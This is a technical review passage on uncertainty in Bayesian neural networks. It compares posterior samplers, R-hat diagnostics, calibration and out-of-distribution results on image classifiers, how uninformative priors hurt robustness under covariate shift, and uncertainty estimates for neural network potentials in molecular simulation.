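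*Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (Schlager, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) uses information from training to set the step sizes of SGHMC, one of the stochastic-gradient samplers in the gap experiments. During training, the optimiser AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Large values suggest a steep direction, in which the sampler should take small steps. The method averages these values within each layer to set the step sizes. The sampler then needs no warm-up, which saves a third of the computation if the warm-up would have been 5,000 steps and the sampling 10,000. The method changes how each chain moves around its own mode but does not add new modes to the ensemble.

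Schlager and colleagues also tested a version of SGHMC that learns its step sizes during warm-up. The step sizes became nearly identical across chains, and the scores were lower than with fixed step sizes. They suspect that a loss of diversity lowered the scores. However, chains with similar step sizes can still make different predictions, and they didn't measure how much the predictions differed.

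### Scores, coverage and run times on held-out data

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues compared a deep ensemble with two Bayesian deep ensembles, one using NUTS and one using the microcanonical sampler. Each ensemble had twelve members with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. The test points were a random 20% of each dataset. The calibration error in the table is the root mean squared difference between stated and actual coverage for 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% predictive intervals, which the paper calls credible intervals.

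| Dataset | Log-likelihood: deep ensemble | Log-likelihood: NUTS | Log-likelihood: microcanonical | Calibration error: deep ensemble | Calibration error: NUTS | Calibration error: microcanonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Bike sharing | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Concrete | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
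| Energy | 1.23 | 2.07 | 2.30 | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Protein | −1.02 | −0.76 | −0.75 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Yacht | 1.62 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.133 |

Sampling raised the log-likelihood on all six datasets, but it clearly improved coverage only on bike sharing, energy and yacht. On airfoil, the log-likelihood rose mainly because the predictions became more accurate. The test error fell from 0.31 to 0.21, while the calibration error stayed about the same. The deep ensemble was overconfident on protein and too uncertain on bike sharing. Both sampled ensembles tended to be slightly too uncertain.

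The size of the gain also depends on how well the deep ensemble was trained. On the energy dataset, sampling with NUTS in this comparison raised the log-likelihood by 0.85, but in the 2024 paper a similar ensemble started at 1.93 and gained only 0.13.

The 2024 experiments also tested the number of chains, using random starts for this test. The predictive intervals were too narrow with few chains or few samples. Their coverage came close to the stated level as either number grew.

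Good coverage here doesn't show that the epistemic uncertainty is right, because these networks also learn a noise level for each input, and adding that noise can produce good coverage even when the credible interval is bad. Far from the training data, the network extrapolates its noise estimate too, and there are no held-out points to check the result against.

The microcanonical sampler saved the most time on large datasets. On the protein dataset, which has about 46,000 observations, training took 12 minutes. Sampling then took 153 minutes with NUTS and 20 with the microcanonical sampler. On the yacht dataset, which has 308 observations, NUTS was slightly faster.

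The mini-batch version made much larger networks practical. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, it raised the log-likelihood of a network with 11.2 million weights from −0.303 to −0.260 and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.4%. Sampling took about 10% longer than training. An older sampler that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size did equally well, with a log-likelihood of −0.258. On small regressions, the mini-batch version matched the full-data version on two of three datasets when both made the same number of passes through the data. On the third, energy, it did worse, scoring 2.02 against 2.20.

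Schlager and colleagues' results suggest that much of the benefit comes from sampling itself. On the protein dataset, with larger networks than in the table, the log-likelihood was −0.717 for the deep ensemble, −0.643 for plain SGHMC from the same starting points, and −0.600 for SGHMC with the best-performing step sizes taken from the optimiser. On a text-prediction task, plain SGHMC scored best.

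All of these results are for held-out data from the training distribution, and none of the four papers, including their appendices, tests the intervals at inputs outside it. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues list out-of-distribution detection as an open question. Sommer, Diao and colleagues report AUROC, a common score in detection studies, but they use it to measure how well the classifier separates the ordinary classes. A gap test would be easy to run, since Foong, Li and colleagues already held out the middle third of the energy and protein datasets in 2019.

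### Is exploration the bottleneck?

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes about as long as training. They name the field's two core problems as exploration and condensing the samples so that people can use them efficiently. For exploration, they recommend running many parallel chains from trained starting points instead of one long chain that has to travel between modes. They consider the error from finite time steps less important than the errors from poor starting points and too few samples.

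In their comparison on the airfoil data, a deep ensemble needed 35 members to match the log-likelihood of one sampled chain, and took longer to run. This is good evidence for sampling, but not for exploring several modes. A single chain started from one trained network probably stayed near that network, so most of its advantage must have come from the samples around it. Similarly, for some image classifiers, one long HMC chain predicts about as well as several, as the next section describes.

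The main dispute is over whether the chains converge. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues split each chain in the microcanonical ensembles into four parts and computed R-hat between them. The values for the weights were lower than with NUTS but still clearly above 1.1, so the chains hadn't converged even within their own neighbourhoods. Harmless movement between equivalent weights may explain some of this. The researchers also acknowledge that the trained starting points and the missing acceptance step bias the samples.

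Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues reject the usual comparison between chains, because an ensemble is supposed to contain chains that disagree. They propose to watch each chain's log-likelihood on held-out data and stop when it levels off. This is reasonable for predicting similar data, but it can't validate an interval far from the training data. In the example with one hidden unit, the stuck chain's log-likelihood would level off almost at once, at the best possible value. And if chains are allowed to disagree, their agreement can no longer be taken as a sign that each mode has the right weight.

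Papamarkou and colleagues argued in 2022 that a chain can give useful predictions without having converged. This supports using sampling in practice, but it also means that a good predictive score is poor evidence that the chain has explored the posterior. Sommer, Diao and colleagues likewise warn that a high log-likelihood doesn't imply that the samples faithfully represent the posterior over functions.

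Sampling around each ensemble member does not always help. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that large enough deep ensembles did better on familiar data than ensembles in which each member had its own approximate posterior, but worse on out-of-distribution data. The sampling papers also contain some weaker results. In a network that classified film reviews, sampling all the weights gave a log-likelihood of −0.544, the same as the deep ensemble's. On the concrete dataset, the average test error in the 2024 experiments rose from 0.32 to 0.70 after 100 samples per chain and only came back to 0.31 after 1,000, although the error varied greatly between runs.

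Better exploration also can't widen an interval that is narrow for another reason. A wrong prior or noise level, for example, would affect every chain in the same way. Pooling ten HMC runs barely changed the intervals of Sheinkman's 20-unit network.

### R-hat at the distant inputs

As in the two-mode example, R-hat detects a disagreement between chains far from the data only if it is computed from the predictions there. With one hidden unit, a chain in each mode predicts 0.5 at $x=0.5$, and R-hat is close to 1. At $x=4$, the chain with a positive $a$ has a mean of about 4 and a standard deviation of 0.26. If the other chain has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, R-hat is about 2.0.

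The R-hat calculation should use the function values $f(x_*)$. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues computed R-hat from simulated observations, which include noise that can hide a disagreement between chains. If two chains have means 0.6 apart and each has a standard deviation of 0.3, R-hat for the function is 1.73. Adding observation noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers R-hat to 1.08.

In a Bayesian deep ensemble, a high R-hat at a distant input doesn't have to mean that something went wrong. With long chains, the share of the estimated variance that comes from differences between chain means is

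$$1-\frac{1}{\hat R^2}.$$

Differences between chains account for 17% of the variance at an R-hat of 1.1 and 75% at an R-hat of 2. When this share is high, the reliability of the interval depends mostly on the number of chains, so running more chains helps more than running longer ones. If the chain means follow a Gaussian distribution, estimating their standard deviation from four chains gives an error of about 41%, compared with about 21% from twelve.

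A low R-hat at $x_*$ doesn't rule out a mode that no chain has visited. This risk is greater when all the starting points come from the same training procedure, which may favour one kind of solution. A harder test is to train a few extra networks that fit the data but predict something different at $x_*$, and start chains from them. If the new chains stay near these networks and their samples are about as probable as those from the original chains, the original ensemble probably missed part of the posterior.

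R-hat also doesn't test whether the model is correct. In the straight-line example from the first section, any number of well-mixed chains would give the same wrong value.

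## Image classifiers sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Besides their one-dimensional regression, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on an image classifier of practical size, a 20-layer residual network, whose layers add corrections to their inputs. The training data were 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They changed the standard design by using smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, because HMC then accepted more proposals. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the likelihood hard to interpret because the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch.

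Each weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5. Each simulated trajectory took 70,248 time steps, and every step needed a gradient over all the images. One sample took about an hour on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Each of three chains ran 50 burn-in trajectories and then drew 240 samples. In total, the chains made about 61 million passes through the training set, compared with 500 for ordinary training.

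### Agreement between the chains

The researchers computed R-hat for every class probability that the network predicted on the CIFAR-10 test set. About 91% of the values were below 1.1. With three chains, 1.1 in their variant of R-hat corresponds to about 1.04 in the formula from the first section, which means that differences between the chain means account for only about 7% of the variance. R-hat was also low for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were in different parts of weight space.

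A single chain found varied functions. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. On a two-dimensional slice through weight space, three samples from the same chain lay on peaks of posterior density that looked separate. Since a chain rarely jumps between isolated modes, paths of high density outside the slice probably connect these peaks.

All of the R-hat values come from ordinary test images, but another comparison gives some indication of how the chains behaved on other inputs. The researchers compared one chain's predictions with the average of the other two, both on ordinary images and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and pixelation, to the test images at five strengths. The two sets of predictions favoured the same class on 94.0% of ordinary images and 86.0% of corrupted ones. The average distance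 between their probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.074 on ordinary images to 0.133 on corrupted ones.

The chains therefore disagreed almost twice as much on corrupted images. This could mean that they were stuck, but an average of 240 samples is also noisier where the samples differ more. Computing R-hat on the corrupted images would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Why confidence is not the width of an interval

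A classifier has one output per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. The network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities after averaging over the posterior samples. It mixes the two kinds of uncertainty that a regression can separate into noise and spread. Researchers separate them in a classifier with the entropy $H=-\sum_y p_y\log p_y$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely:

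$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y\mid x,w))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic term is the mutual information between the class and the weights. It is zero if every sampled network predicts the same probabilities.

The table shows three cases with two classes, in which the logistic function turns one output $f$ into the probability of class 1. In each case, $f$ has one value in half of the posterior samples and a different value in the other half.

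| Values of $f$ | Standard deviation of $f$ | Confidence | Total entropy | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| −4.6 and 4.6 | 4.6 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 5 and 50 | 22.5 | 99.7% | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The first two rows have the same confidence, although the samples agree perfectly in one row and conflict in the other. In the last row, the output has by far the widest credible interval, but every sample favours the same class, so confidence is close to 1. A wide interval for $f$ therefore doesn't guarantee low confidence.

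On some test images, the probability of the true class was close to 1 in some HMC samples and close to 0 in others. Many of the sampled networks were overconfident individually, but their averaged predictions were much better calibrated.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Izmailov and colleagues used confidence to tell CIFAR-10 test images from those in CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of objects, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. A detector flags every image whose confidence is below a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unfamiliar images that it flags against the share of familiar images that it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies. The area under this curve, the AUC-ROC, is also the score in D'Angelo and Henning's image tests. Here it is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a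 lower confidence than a random familiar one.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC did slightly better than the deep ensemble, but on SVHN it was far behind the two methods designed for detection. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images had Gaussian distributions of equal width, a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images would also accept about half of the SVHN images at an AUROC of 0.881, and about 4% at 0.991.

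ODIN adjusts the outputs and the image to separate the confidences for familiar and unfamiliar images more clearly. The Mahalanobis method fits a Gaussian to each class's features in the last hidden layer. Instead of confidence, it uses the distance from a new image's features to the nearest class, relative to the usual variation. Images of house numbers can have unusual features even when the network assigns high confidence to one of its ten classes.

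Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty about an image's label differs from uncertainty about whether the image is unfamiliar. They tested ordinary trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of these photographs show objects from several classes, so the label is uncertain even though the image is familiar. Scores based on label uncertainty separated these images from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6.

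They found that distances between features can fail too. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis method scored 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats. The method's score of 0.991 on house numbers therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of unfamiliar image. HMC's lower score also doesn't show that its posterior was wrong, since a correct posterior over labels can still be poor at detecting unfamiliar images.

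### The loss of accuracy on corrupted images

The results on the corrupted images were more surprising, because these images still show the ten classes from training and a good classifier should recognise many of them. The table gives the accuracies from Izmailov and colleagues, and those for CIFAR-10-C are averages over all corruptions and strengths. SGLD is one of the stochastic-gradient samplers from the gap experiments.

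| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |

HMC had the best accuracy on ordinary images and the worst on corrupted ones. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single trained network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) set out to explain this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. "Covariate shift" means that the inputs change but the correct answer for each input doesn't.

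The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller networks. On MNIST digits, a convolutional network sampled with HMC under heavier-tailed priors did no better than guessing when they added fog to the images or brightened them, whereas a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Each experiment used only one HMC chain of 100 iterations. But in a test on MNIST, accuracy changed little between 100 and 1,200 samples, so too few samples are unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy.

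### Weights that keep their prior

Pixels near the border of the MNIST images are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The researchers call them dead pixels. A hidden unit $j$ in the first layer receives $a_j=b_j+\sum_i x_iw_{ij}$. Suppose $x_k$ is zero in all the training images, and write $w_{\text{rest}}$ for all the weights except $w_{kj}$.

1. The product $x_kw_{kj}$ is always zero in training, so the likelihood doesn't depend on $w_{kj}$.
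2. The usual prior treats the weights as independent, so $p(w)=p(w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{kj})$.
3. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(w\mid D)=\underbrace{\frac{p(D\mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})}{p(D)}}_{\text{posterior of the other weights}}\;p(w_{kj}).$$

The posterior of $w_{kj}$ equals its prior however many images the network is trained on, as with the inactive hidden unit in the first section. Even a perfect sampler would draw the weights for the dead pixels at random from the prior, so this problem comes from the prior rather than from poor mixing.

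Ordinary training instead searches for the weights with the highest posterior density. A Gaussian prior peaks at zero, so training sets $w_{kj}$ to zero, and the trained network ignores the pixel.

Suppose an image has 100 dead pixels, and somebody adds noise with standard deviation 3 to each. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 on the weights, a hidden unit's input shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of about $0.1\times\sqrt{100\times 9}=3$. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used this noise level and prior on MNIST. In a linear model these shifts would average to zero, so they would widen the interval without changing the mean prediction. A ReLU unit sets negative inputs to 0, so the shifts change the mean prediction as well as the spread. For example, if the rest of the image gives the unit an input of −1, its output is 0 in the trained network, but the average over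 posterior samples is about 0.76.

If a dead pixel becomes bright enough, its random weights determine almost the whole output of a ReLU network. Any given sampled network then tends to choose the same class whatever the rest of the image shows.

### From dead pixels to linear dependencies

CIFAR-10 photographs have no black border, so dead pixels alone can't explain the result there. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues extended the lemma to any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. Suppose two pixels always have the same value $x$. The hidden unit receives $x(w_1+w_2)$ from them, so the data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. If a corrupted image has pixel values $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$, the unit also receives $\delta(w_1-w_2)$, and the prior alone determines $w_1-w_2$.

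In general, let the training inputs satisfy $\sum_i c_ix_i=c_0$ for some constants, scaled so that $c_0^2+\sum_i c_i^2=1$. If the weights and biases of the first layer have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\alpha^2$, then the combination

$$\sum_i c_iw_{ij}-c_0b_j$$

keeps its prior, $\mathcal N(0,\alpha^2)$. The proof rotates the axes so that this combination becomes a single weight. Its input is always zero in training, and the rotation leaves the Gaussian prior unchanged, so the dead-pixel lemma applies. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter all over the image, the dependencies that matter are those within the patches that the filter covers.

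The researchers tested this by looking at the weights along the principal components of the MNIST images, which are perpendicular directions sorted by how much the images vary along them. Along the directions with the least variation, the weights in the HMC samples almost exactly followed their prior distribution, and the trained network's weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt HMC but not the trained network. Along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two were about equally robust.

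Small training sets leave more directions in weight space unconstrained. Fifty training images can constrain at most 50 of the 785 directions for each hidden unit's 784 weights and bias. With 50 images, HMC was only 53.4% accurate on ordinary MNIST test images, compared with 66.4% for a single trained network. With 1,000 images, both were about 90% accurate.

Mean-field variational inference avoids part of the problem because it is less flexible. In the example with two equal pixels, it can keep the sum $w_1+w_2$ precise only by making both weights precise, which also constrains the difference $w_1-w_2$. The same restriction made its intervals too narrow in the gap experiments. Under strong Gaussian noise on MNIST, the mean-field network was 62.5% accurate, compared with 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for a single trained network. Good accuracy on corrupted images can therefore indicate a poor approximation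 to the posterior.

The theory best explains the effect of noise, which breaks the dependencies in every direction. Shifting an image sideways leaves its patches almost unchanged, and convolutional networks sampled with HMC handled such shifts well. The evidence for the theory is less direct for the 44% result under pixelation, because the researchers tested their explanation on smaller networks and only expect it to hold for the 20-layer network.

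### Priors that follow the training inputs

If the prior causes the problem, a different prior might fix it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed EmpCov, a Gaussian prior for the first layer's weights with covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ now sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a principal component in which the inputs have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the weights have a prior variance of $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is just $\epsilon$. Convolutional layers use the covariance of image patches instead.

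For a convolutional network on MNIST, this prior raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which drastically changes scattered pixels. On CIFAR-10, it made HMC competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, but HMC still did worse than a single trained network on images with reduced contrast.

EmpCov hardly helped against brightness and fog on MNIST. These corruptions raise the average pixel value, and adding a constant $c$ to every pixel adds $c$ times the sum of a filter's weights to that filter's output. The researchers therefore tried a second prior, SumFilter, which multiplies the usual Gaussian by a Laplace distribution that favours sums near zero. It greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but didn't help against Gaussian noise. Each prior corrects for a particular kind of change, so a user would need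 some idea of which changes to expect.

Sharpening the posterior is another way to shrink the unconstrained weights. Raising it to the power $1/T$, with a "temperature" $T$ below 1, concentrates it around its peaks. If the data don't constrain a weight whose Gaussian prior has variance $\alpha^2$, its posterior variance falls from $\alpha^2$ to $T\alpha^2$, so at $T=0.01$ its standard deviation is a tenth as large. Sharpening helped against some kinds of noise, but on MNIST it reduced accuracy under brightness and stripes, and it did not help significantly on average.

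These remedies have a drawback for anyone who wants wide intervals at unfamiliar inputs. If a network has small weights in a direction that never varied in training, its output changes little when a new input varies in that direction. That is right if the change is noise, but if it comes from a new kind of object, the samples will disagree less than they would under the ordinary prior. D'Angelo and Henning found the same conflict with periodic functions.

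*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) presents VIDS, a method intended to increase uncertainty when inputs lie far from the training data. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods under such shifts. One of its examples has two input variables, one of which is fixed during training.

### Did confidence fall with accuracy?

A classifier that is right 44% of the time isn't overconfident if its average confidence is also 44%. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the absolute differences between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups. Because the differences are absolute, the error doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low.

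On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, HMC was slightly underconfident. On corrupted images, results from the small convolutional network of Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues give some evidence that confidence fell. HMC was less accurate than a single trained network on most corruptions, yet on average it had better log-likelihood and calibration error, which would be very unlikely unless it was less confident in its mistakes.

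That protection was weaker under strong corruption. At the highest strength, HMC did worse than the single network on both measures for pixelation and impulse noise, and deep ensembles did much better than HMC overall. With the 20-layer network, HMC had a slightly worse average log-likelihood than a single network at the highest strength, and the calibration errors were mixed. EmpCov was the only version of HMC that consistently matched deep ensembles on both measures.

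Neither team reports the average confidence or the epistemic part of the entropy on corrupted images. Those numbers would show whether the samples disagreed more, and whether they disagreed enough. The dead-pixel argument suggests they should disagree, because each sample has its own random weights. But if the random shifts favour one class in most samples, the averaged prediction can be wrong and confident.

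Newer sampling methods haven't removed the problem either. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) samples weights around an already trained network. The method's log-likelihood was competitive with other approximations on only some of the fifteen kinds of CIFAR-10 corruption tested, and on digits rotated by up to about 30 degrees.

### Measured uncertainty in larger networks

The experiments so far compared methods on a network of fixed size. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied the size of the network and of the training set. They expected larger networks to be more uncertain, because more weights allow more ways to fit the same data. For inference, they used ensembles of ten trained networks and dropout with 30 random passes instead of Markov chains, and they measured the epistemic part of the entropy.

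On MNIST, the epistemic uncertainty for test images fell as the hidden layers grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with little training data, where the researchers had expected a peak. They call this the hole. When they used epistemic uncertainty to detect house numbers, the AUC in this region was below 0.5, so the networks tended to be more uncertain about familiar images than unfamiliar ones. The same happened for small networks with a lot of data. Detection worked well for large networks with a lot of data.

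Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. Averaging reduces disagreement. If the members of an ensemble have independent outputs with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $M$ members has variance $\sigma^2/M$. The difference between the averages of two groups of 12 such networks therefore has a standard deviation 29% as large as the difference between two single networks.

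Kirsch confirmed this effect with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups of networks grew, the disagreement between groups on house numbers collapsed, and detection slowly got worse. On MNIST, widening the networks in an ensemble also reduced their disagreement, even on pictures of clothing, but the detection score improved slightly, which was possible because AUC depends only on the order of the values. The shrinking disagreement would still be a problem for a user who needs a threshold or interval width that stays valid across models.

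Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement in one wide network by extracting ten smaller networks from it, each with different weights switched off. The ten disagreed almost as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble. But the procedure rewarded the smaller networks for using different weights, so it may have created some of this disagreement. Kirsch notes that the result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

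The hole is evidence about ensembles and dropout, and doesn't show that an exact posterior becomes too certain in wide networks. In the gap experiments, even infinitely wide networks stayed uncertain away from the data. Running HMC on classifiers of several widths would test whether exact inference also loses uncertainty as networks widen.

More training data can also reduce the uncertainty about unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer, with a Laplace approximation, to classify images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from an existing network. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until its performance was close to that of a single trained network. They argue that unlimited data would remove all epistemic uncertainty, even though unfamiliar images would still exist.

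The dead-pixel lemma is an exception to that argument. Training on a million more digits with black borders would leave the weights on the border pixels exactly as uncertain as before. The exception doesn't cover an unfamiliar image that differs only in features that already vary in the training data, because more data would reduce the uncertainty in those features' weights. Raina and Schmah found an advantage for Bayesian detection when they used at most 5,000 training images, which still leave many of these weights uncertain.

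## Molecular simulation, astronomy emulators and a fine-tuned language model

In a molecular simulation, the network's own errors can produce unfamiliar inputs, whereas in the image experiments researchers chose them. A neural network potential predicts the energy of a set of atoms from their positions, and the slope of that energy gives the force on each atom. The simulation moves the atoms a tiny step according to these forces, computes new forces and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Each output affects the next input, so a few wrong forces can push the atoms into a configuration that isn't in the training data.

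An energy that is too low can then trap the simulation there. At temperature $T$, a long simulation visits a configuration with energy $U$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-U/k_BT)$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, $k_BT$ is about 2.5 kJ/mol. If the network predicts an energy 25 kJ/mol too low for some configuration, the simulation visits it about 22,000 times as often as it should. Training can't correct such a "hole" if no training configuration lies near it, but the user could at least see from a wide credible interval that the prediction is uncertain.

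### One chain and ten chains on a simple potential

Thaler, Doehner and Zavadlav (2022), in *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials*, tested whether sampled networks give this warning. They used a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight, and compared a single chain, several chains with random starts, and a deep ensemble. Their first test was the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the energy of two particles at distance $d$:

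$$U(d)=4\varepsilon\left[\left(\frac{r_0}{d}\right)^{12}-\left(\frac{r_0}{d}\right)^{6}\right]$$

Here $r_0$ sets the length scale and $\varepsilon$ is the depth of the energy well. The training data were 100 noise-free points with $d$ between $1.06r_0$ and $1.18r_0$, near the bottom of the well. The energy stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $-0.84\varepsilon$ in that range but rises to $6.6\varepsilon$ at $0.9r_0$. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units, small enough for the researchers to run NUTS with ten chains as a reference.

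All of the methods fitted the well closely. Outside it, the single SGLD chain was highly overconfident, while the intervals from ten SGLD chains and from an ensemble of ten networks contained the true curve over a broad range of distances. Compared with NUTS, the ensemble's intervals were too narrow at short distances, and the ten SGLD chains' intervals were too wide at medium distances. A single NUTS chain also stayed in one mode, so small-batch gradients can't be the only reason the single SGLD chain did.

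Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, found varied functions within one HMC chain on images. The noise level may explain part of the difference. On the Lennard-Jones data, the Bayesian methods estimated the noise at only about $0.001\varepsilon$. At that level, missing all 100 points by $0.01\varepsilon$ lowers the log density by 5,000 units, so a chain can move very little. With noise of $0.05\varepsilon$, the same misfit lowers it by only 2 units. When Thaler and colleagues fixed the noise at that value, a single NUTS chain gave wide intervals outside the data, but the error inside the training range was $0.044\varepsilon$, compared with $0.014\varepsilon$ for the reference. A single chain can therefore produce wide intervals because the assumed noise is too high.

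The ten-chain reference isn't an exact posterior either. Like a Bayesian deep ensemble, it can give the modes the wrong weights. NUTS and the methods that use less compute share this weakness, so their results could agree even when the weights are wrong.

The uncertainty peaked at distances between $1.4r_0$ and $1.8r_0$ and then shrank, because the network's input functions force the energy to zero at $2.5r_0$. The true value there is $-0.016\varepsilon$, so the narrow interval is almost right. As with the periodic kernel, correct prior knowledge justified confidence far from the data.

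### Liquid water at a new temperature

The next test was a coarse-grained model of water, which represents each molecule as a single particle. Thaler and colleagues took 100 snapshots of 1,000 molecules from an atomistic simulation at 298 K, used 80 for training, and fitted the forces on the particles. Many arrangements of the atoms correspond to the same particle positions, so the forces are very noisy. All the methods had test errors within about 1 kJ/(mol nm) of the estimated noise, which was 136.6 kJ/(mol nm).

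This noise averages out over a simulation. The researchers ran a separate simulation with each sampled potential and used the spread of the results as the credible interval, which also includes a little error from the simulations' finite length. They compared the angles between neighbouring molecules with those in the atomistic simulation. At 298 K, the ensemble's interval of two standard deviations covered the atomistic curve. Both the single chain and the multiple chains were overconfident. With multiple chains, this was mainly because the mean was less accurate.

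At 260 K, a temperature absent from the training data, the mean predictions of all three methods had similar errors. The single chain was highly overconfident, but several chains and the ensemble gave accurate intervals.

The networks could disagree at 260 K because they had a temperature input. It consisted of two learned vectors, one multiplied by $k_BT$ and the other divided by it. In a simplified version, a hidden unit receives $u\tau+v/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature divided by 298 K. Since $\tau=1$ in all the training data, the data constrain only the sum $u+v$, just as two pixels that are always equal constrain only the sum of their weights. At 260 K, the unit receives

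$$0.872\,(u+v)+0.274\,v,$$

and the data leave $v$ free. Thaler and colleagues checked the effect of this input on the density of water, using the deep ensemble. With the temperature input, the interval widened away from 298 K and contained the atomistic value. Without it, the interval barely widened and was overconfident, as in the straight-line example. The width at 260 K comes from the prior or, in an ensemble, from the random starting weights. Good coverage for water therefore doesn't guarantee it for another liquid.

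The chains in these comparisons also sampled a posterior sharpened with a temperature of 0.01, rather than the ordinary one. With the sharpened posterior, a single chain worked well with 30 snapshots. With the ordinary posterior, it needed 1,000, and its simulations were unstable with 30 or 100 snapshots and inaccurate with 300. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the usual likelihood may undercount the information in each snapshot, although they consider this less clear for forces than for energies.

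This temperature narrows each mode and multiplies every drop in log density between modes by 100, so the 21.5-unit drop in the earlier two-mode example would become 2,150. *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that sharpening typically slows mixing. So some of the single chain's overconfidence on water may come from the sharpening, though the Lennard-Jones chain got stuck even without sharpening.

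The ensemble was also much easier to train. Each of its eight networks made at most 100 passes through the data, compared with 10,000 for each chain. One of the eight chains produced poor potentials, and the researchers left it out.

### Alanine dipeptide and the error that no method captured

Alanine dipeptide is a small molecule whose shape depends mainly on two angles. Thaler and colleagues modelled its ten heavy atoms and left out the hydrogen atoms and the surrounding water. They again used a sharpened posterior and trained on 400,000 configurations from an atomistic simulation at 300 K. For each method, they ran 40 simulations of 100 nanoseconds.

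One of the 40 simulations fell into a hole with the single chain, 7 with eight chains and 13 with the ensemble. After the researchers removed these simulations, the single chain again showed far too little uncertainty. The intervals from eight chains and the ensemble were also too narrow to account for the error in the angles.

Poor exploration doesn't explain this error. Relative entropy minimisation, which fits the distribution of configurations instead of the forces, reproduced the free energy surface accurately with the same model and data. It gave the right probability for each pair of angles, so the network can represent a good potential. But under the posterior based on forces, that potential is $e^{-25872}$ times as probable as one from the chain.

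A tiny difference in force error is enough to produce this ratio, because the training set contains 12 million force components and the likelihood treats their errors as independent. If the prior contributes little to the ratio, the force error of the better potential is at most about 0.2% larger. Even a perfect sampler would exclude the better potential, because the likelihood depends on the accuracy of the forces, while the user wants accurate probabilities for the angles. Thaler and colleagues call this systematic uncertainty. They also suspect numerical errors from the simulation's finite time steps, which relative entropy minimisation can correct but force matching can't.

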